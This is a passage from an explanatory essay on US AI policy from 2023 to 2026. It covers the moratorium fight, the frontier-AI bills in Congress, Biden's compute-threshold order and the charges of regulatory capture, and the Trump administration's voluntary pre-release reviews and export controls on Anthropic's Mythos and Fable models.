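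Hawley and at least two other Republican senators, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, broke with their party and opposed the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general also opposed it, The Dispatch reported. Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, negotiated a compromise with Blackburn that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some kinds of law. Conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office to change her mind. She abandoned the deal and backed an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 in the early hours of July 1.

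The lopsided vote exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself supported the amendment once he saw that he would lose. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, credits safety groups with much of the victory but doubts that it showed wide support for their cause. Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium while she thought it would spare laws protecting children and creative artists. Her concern for artists went back at least to the NO FAKES draft, which she had helped write two years earlier. Newton was right that Republicans were turning against the moratorium, but his headline only loosely describes Blackburn's position, because a senator could oppose the moratorium without having changed her mind about dangerous models.

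Trump later revived the idea of a moratorium. Newton responded with Platformer's *How Trump is converting Republicans to AI safety*. Its subtitle joked that the new push had "the right talking like effective altruists," members of a philanthropic movement long concerned with AI risk. By May 2026, Newton thought a moratorium was even less likely to pass. In Platformer's *The Trump administration’s AI doomer moment*, he cited growing public anger at data centers and alarm in Washington over Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding ways to attack computer systems.

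### Congress in December 2026

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan soon proposed a narrower limit on state laws in a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal plan yet for the safety of frontier models, the most capable of their time, but thought this clause made it harmful overall. In July the two representatives introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

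*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer on December 4, 2026, compared three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended.

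The third, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, comes closest to what Altman requested in 2023, because a developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model. By 2025, Altman had turned against prior approval. In a May 2026 column, when the White House was considering a review of new models before release, Newton discussed critics' fears that the administration would use a licensing regime to censor models it considered "woke" or to press companies for favors. He thought "some level of worrying" was warranted. The risk of such abuse under the MONITOR Act would depend largely on the grounds on which officials could refuse approval and on whether a company could challenge a refusal in court.

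## Biden's executive order and whether the companies' calls for rules were sincere

After a trip to Washington, Newton gave his fullest answer to whether the companies' calls for rules were sincere. On October 30, 2023, he sat in the East Room of the White House while Biden signed an executive order on AI that ran to more than 100 pages. His Platformer report, *Biden seeks to rein in AI*, described the order in its subtitle as giving the AI companies "the guardrails they asked for." That Friday, he also discussed the signing in the Hard Fork episode *Casey Goes to the White House* (2023).

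### What the order required

The order's main safety rule used a compute threshold, the kind of test Altman had told senators would be easiest to write. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A computer doing a billion billion of them every second would take about three years to reach that number.

According to Newton, a company whose model crossed the threshold had to test it for safety and give the government the results before releasing it to the public. He thought this would make it harder for a "rogue (and extremely rich) company" to build a very powerful model in secret. But the rule gave officials no power to reject a model, so it was much weaker than the license requirement Altman had proposed in May.

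Congress had passed no law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets a president direct private industry for national defense. Newton explained that this gave the order the force of law while it lasted, and that companies that ignored their new duties risked legal trouble. He noted that the next president could reverse the order.

Much of the rest instructed federal agencies. Biden told the audience that faked recordings of his voice had sometimes fooled him. His order put the Commerce Department in charge of standards for watermarks and other ways to show where a recording or image came from. Makers of advanced models had to check whether their systems could help someone develop a biological weapon. Agencies would also look into using AI for cheaper drugs, tutoring and defense against cyberattacks.

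Newton thought the order avoided some important subjects. He quoted Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who had reviewed the order for the newsletter AI Snake Oil and found a "glaring absence of transparency requirements" about things like training data and the people paid to label it. A company would have to show officials its test results, but outside researchers might never see them.

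The order also avoided the dispute over open-source models. Newton asked Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whether the government had taken a view, and she said it was still watching. Prabhakar, who had worked in venture capital and run the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, told him she would call open-source AI "democratizing" in her old investing job and "proliferating" at the Defense Department.

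### The charge of capture

In the same dispute, Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning research division and now taught at Stanford, had just told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open-source AI, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction." He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, accused OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. He thought the real catastrophe would be a few companies controlling AI, and he said very few academics believed in the doomsday scenarios.

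This is a serious argument against a strict licensing law, and it holds even if the executives believe what they say about the danger. Any small firm would face compliance costs, but an open-source developer would have a worse problem, because it cannot monitor or recall a model that strangers have already downloaded. If a license required either, releasing the weights would in effect become illegal. Lawmakers would normally hesitate to impose such burdens on small firms and university researchers, but they might accept them if they believed the alternative was extinction.

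The accusers had interests of their own. Meta gave its models away and stood to lose from any limit on doing so. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 paper on regulatory capture, Wei, Ezell and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that make the accusation when it suits them, and list LeCun's posts among their examples. They also list the May Senate hearing at which Altman testified. The accusers' interests do not make the accusation false, but they mean that nobody in this argument was neutral.

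On CNBC the day after the signing, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, politely disagreed with LeCun. He said at least some regulation was already necessary, because it would be a mistake to wait until the eve of something dangerous. "I think we want to get ahead of that," he said. This is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't answer LeCun's objection, because even early rules can fall hardest on the firms least able to bear them.

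### Newton's two conclusions

Newton called LeCun "pugnacious" and said Ng's remarks had "raised eyebrows," but he neither endorsed the charge of capture nor tried to rebut it when he reported this exchange. He gave his own judgement in two conclusions at the end of the piece.

Newton first concluded that AI "is being regulated at the right time." He believed the government had learned from its near-total neglect of social media, and that the industry deserved "at least some credit" because Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "pushed early and loudly for regulation." He thought the two men wanted to avoid ending up like the social media executives who had sat before Congress asking for forgiveness. That motive is ordinary self-interest, and it requires neither a fear of extinction nor a plan to crush competitors. It was Newton's own interpretation, and he gave no evidence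 for it in the piece.

He also concluded that, "for better and for worse," the government was regulating the industry "largely on its own terms." The order gave developers more paperwork but did not "really create any hurdles," and they could keep building more or less as before. He expected the European Union's AI Act, which might take effect the following year, to make the United States the most permissive market once again.

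The second conclusion weakens the first as evidence of sincerity. A company that feared its own product would have welcomed this order, and so would one that only wanted to look responsible, because the order required very little of either. A rule that delayed a profitable release would have been a better test. Altman's later opposition to prior approval suggests how he might have reacted to such a rule, though by then he had come to doubt that policymakers could keep up. Newton did not treat the matter as settled, and wrote that the companies now had a chance to show that the administration had been right to trust them.

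### How an industry shapes its own rules

Wei, Ezell and their two co-authors interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024, a few months after the order, to find out how an industry gets rules on its own terms, a question Newton did not go into. They define capture more broadly than Ng and LeCun did. Under their definition, industry influence counts as capture only if the resulting policy harms the public interest, but that policy can be too weak as well as too strict.

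They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with experts at European and British organizations. They contacted nobody who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These were the most common answers:

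| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer officials toward certain problems, or offer their own practices as the default rules |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials in private or at dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university research or supply the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models and publicize the flattering ones |
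| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and to technical experts from industry |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence news coverage, which in turn influences officials |

The most common worry among the experts was that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those played it down. One said companies were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful. Another thought the idea did not apply to an industry of "billion-dollar training runs," since the price of entry already kept most rivals out. Most experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy by then, although many were uneasy about how much influence the industry had.

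The study is small, and some of its subjects came through the authors' personal contacts. Showing the experts a list may also have prompted them to mention channels they would not have thought of themselves. The study counted how many experts considered a channel important, which cannot show how much that channel changed any law. Still, none of the experts had an employer to protect among the accused companies, and most were troubled by something other than the simple version of the capture charge.

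According to Newton, the testing rule in Biden's order built on voluntary commitments that 15 large technology companies had made to the White House over the previous few months. An expert at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that announcements like these "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that when the government turns a large firm's existing practices into law, the firm avoids spending more on compliance, while its competitors have to come up to the same level. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial, and a government short of expertise has to start somewhere. But this is a plausible account of how the industry came to face rules based largely on its own practices.

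### Whom the threshold burdened

The order's threshold would have been a strange way to protect the leading laboratories from competition, because on the day Biden signed the order, the testing rule applied to no leading model that people could buy or download. Newton reported that the threshold was above GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time. OpenAI has not published the amount of computing power it used to train GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

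The first companies to exceed the threshold would probably be the ones LeCun had accused. Newton expected the rule to cover the next models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A start-up or a university laboratory could not have afforded a training run five times the size of GPT-4's, so the rule placed almost no burden on small competitors in 2023. That might have changed as computing got cheaper, the problem Timothy B. Lee had seen in a fixed threshold for licensing. Meta could have afforded such a run and would then have had to test its model and report the results, but the rule Newton described would not have stopped it from publishing the weights afterward.

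The threshold better fits the other kind of capture, which most of the experts feared. It exempted every product the companies were already selling, and even models above it were mainly subject to testing and reporting requirements. But there is also an innocent explanation. Altman had told senators that he was mainly worried about future systems, and a government that agreed with him would naturally set the threshold above current ones. This would have harmed the public only if a model below the threshold turned out to be dangerous.

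That could have happened. Tech Policy Press describes computing power as a useful screen but a poor definition of risk. A company can plan a training run to stay just under the limit. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, and further training after the main run can make a model much more capable at little extra cost. A company acting in good faith might have tested such a model anyway, but the order would not have required it to. The threshold is therefore evidence against Ng and LeCun's account, at least for this order, and supports Newton's milder complaint that the rules required little of the industry.

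### Repeal, and the return of government review

The order lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, and three days later signed another order that, in Newton's words, "effectively ended safety testing requirements." By then, suspicion of regulatory capture was close to government policy. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that companies asking for regulation might simply be trying to crush their future competitors. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering." Newton recalled both remarks in Platformer in May 2026, and wrote that after the Paris speech he had criticized the "dangerous negligence" of a policy that amounted to waiting to see what happened.

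He wrote because the administration had begun to change its mind. Anthropic's Mythos model, which was good at attacking computer systems, had alarmed officials so much that they opposed the company's plan to give it to about 120 companies instead of 50. The New York Times reported that the White House was considering a formal review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the government early access to their models. A Commerce Department body, called the AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it in 2025, would examine them.

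Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thought this looked much like the system under Biden. He wrote that he wished officials had taken the dangers seriously all along, but that he would "settle for the administration taking them seriously now." Officials could use a veto over a company's next product to punish it, and Newton called the worry about such political abuse partly warranted. He asked readers to imagine an AI version of the Federal Communications Commission under Brendan Carr, whom critics accuse of using his agency's powers to pressure broadcasters. In the same column, he described the administration's effort to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose.

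Trump signed the resulting order on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary arrangement. A developer can ask whether a model is a "covered frontier model" and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The threshold is based on capability, as Altman preferred in 2023, but it covers only cyberattacks. Because the test is classified, developers cannot apply it themselves, unlike Biden's numerical threshold, which they could check.

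The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that it could not lawfully have done so because, unlike Biden's order, it invoked no statute, and Congress had passed no new one. A permit requirement without such backing would soon have failed in court.

### Voluntary in name

Within two weeks, on June 12, the administration used a different power when the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to Mythos and to Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) called the resulting ban on foreign users of Fable "chaotic" and a possible preview of how the administration would regulate AI. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August, the controls forced both models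 out of public access altogether.

OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had requested this, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the limited release as a response to pressure. Altman, who had once asked Congress to create an agency that could withhold a license, announced the delay as "bad news." His two positions conflict less than they seem to, because he had proposed published standards and independent audits, and the government had given him neither. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

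The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute and a frequent critic of Trump, concluded that the government was now running a licensing system without admitting it. The institute accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same, but it objected that nobody outside could check. Officials could, for example, give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. That example is hypothetical, as were the abuses Newton discussed in May. But the White House showed over the summer that it could hold back a major release without a licensing law, which makes the danger Newton described more practical than when he wrote.

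The administration finished the detailed rules for its voluntary reviews at the beginning of August. An official confirmed this to CBS News but would not describe the contents, and the White House arranged to discuss them with companies the next day (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had not published the rules by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On October 13, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that they remained secret and that it was unclear which models they covered or who had access to them. Adam Conner also wrote the institute's August article, so the two pieces are not independent assessments, but the secrecy is not in dispute.

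This secrecy has led to a new version of the regulatory capture charge. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the rules published, and that the administration had largely left open-source developers out when it previewed them. Large companies can therefore prepare for a review whose terms their smaller rivals have not seen. This is a real advantage, but the new system has also hurt large companies. The government withdrew Anthropic's models from the public and delayed OpenAI's, which neither company had asked for.
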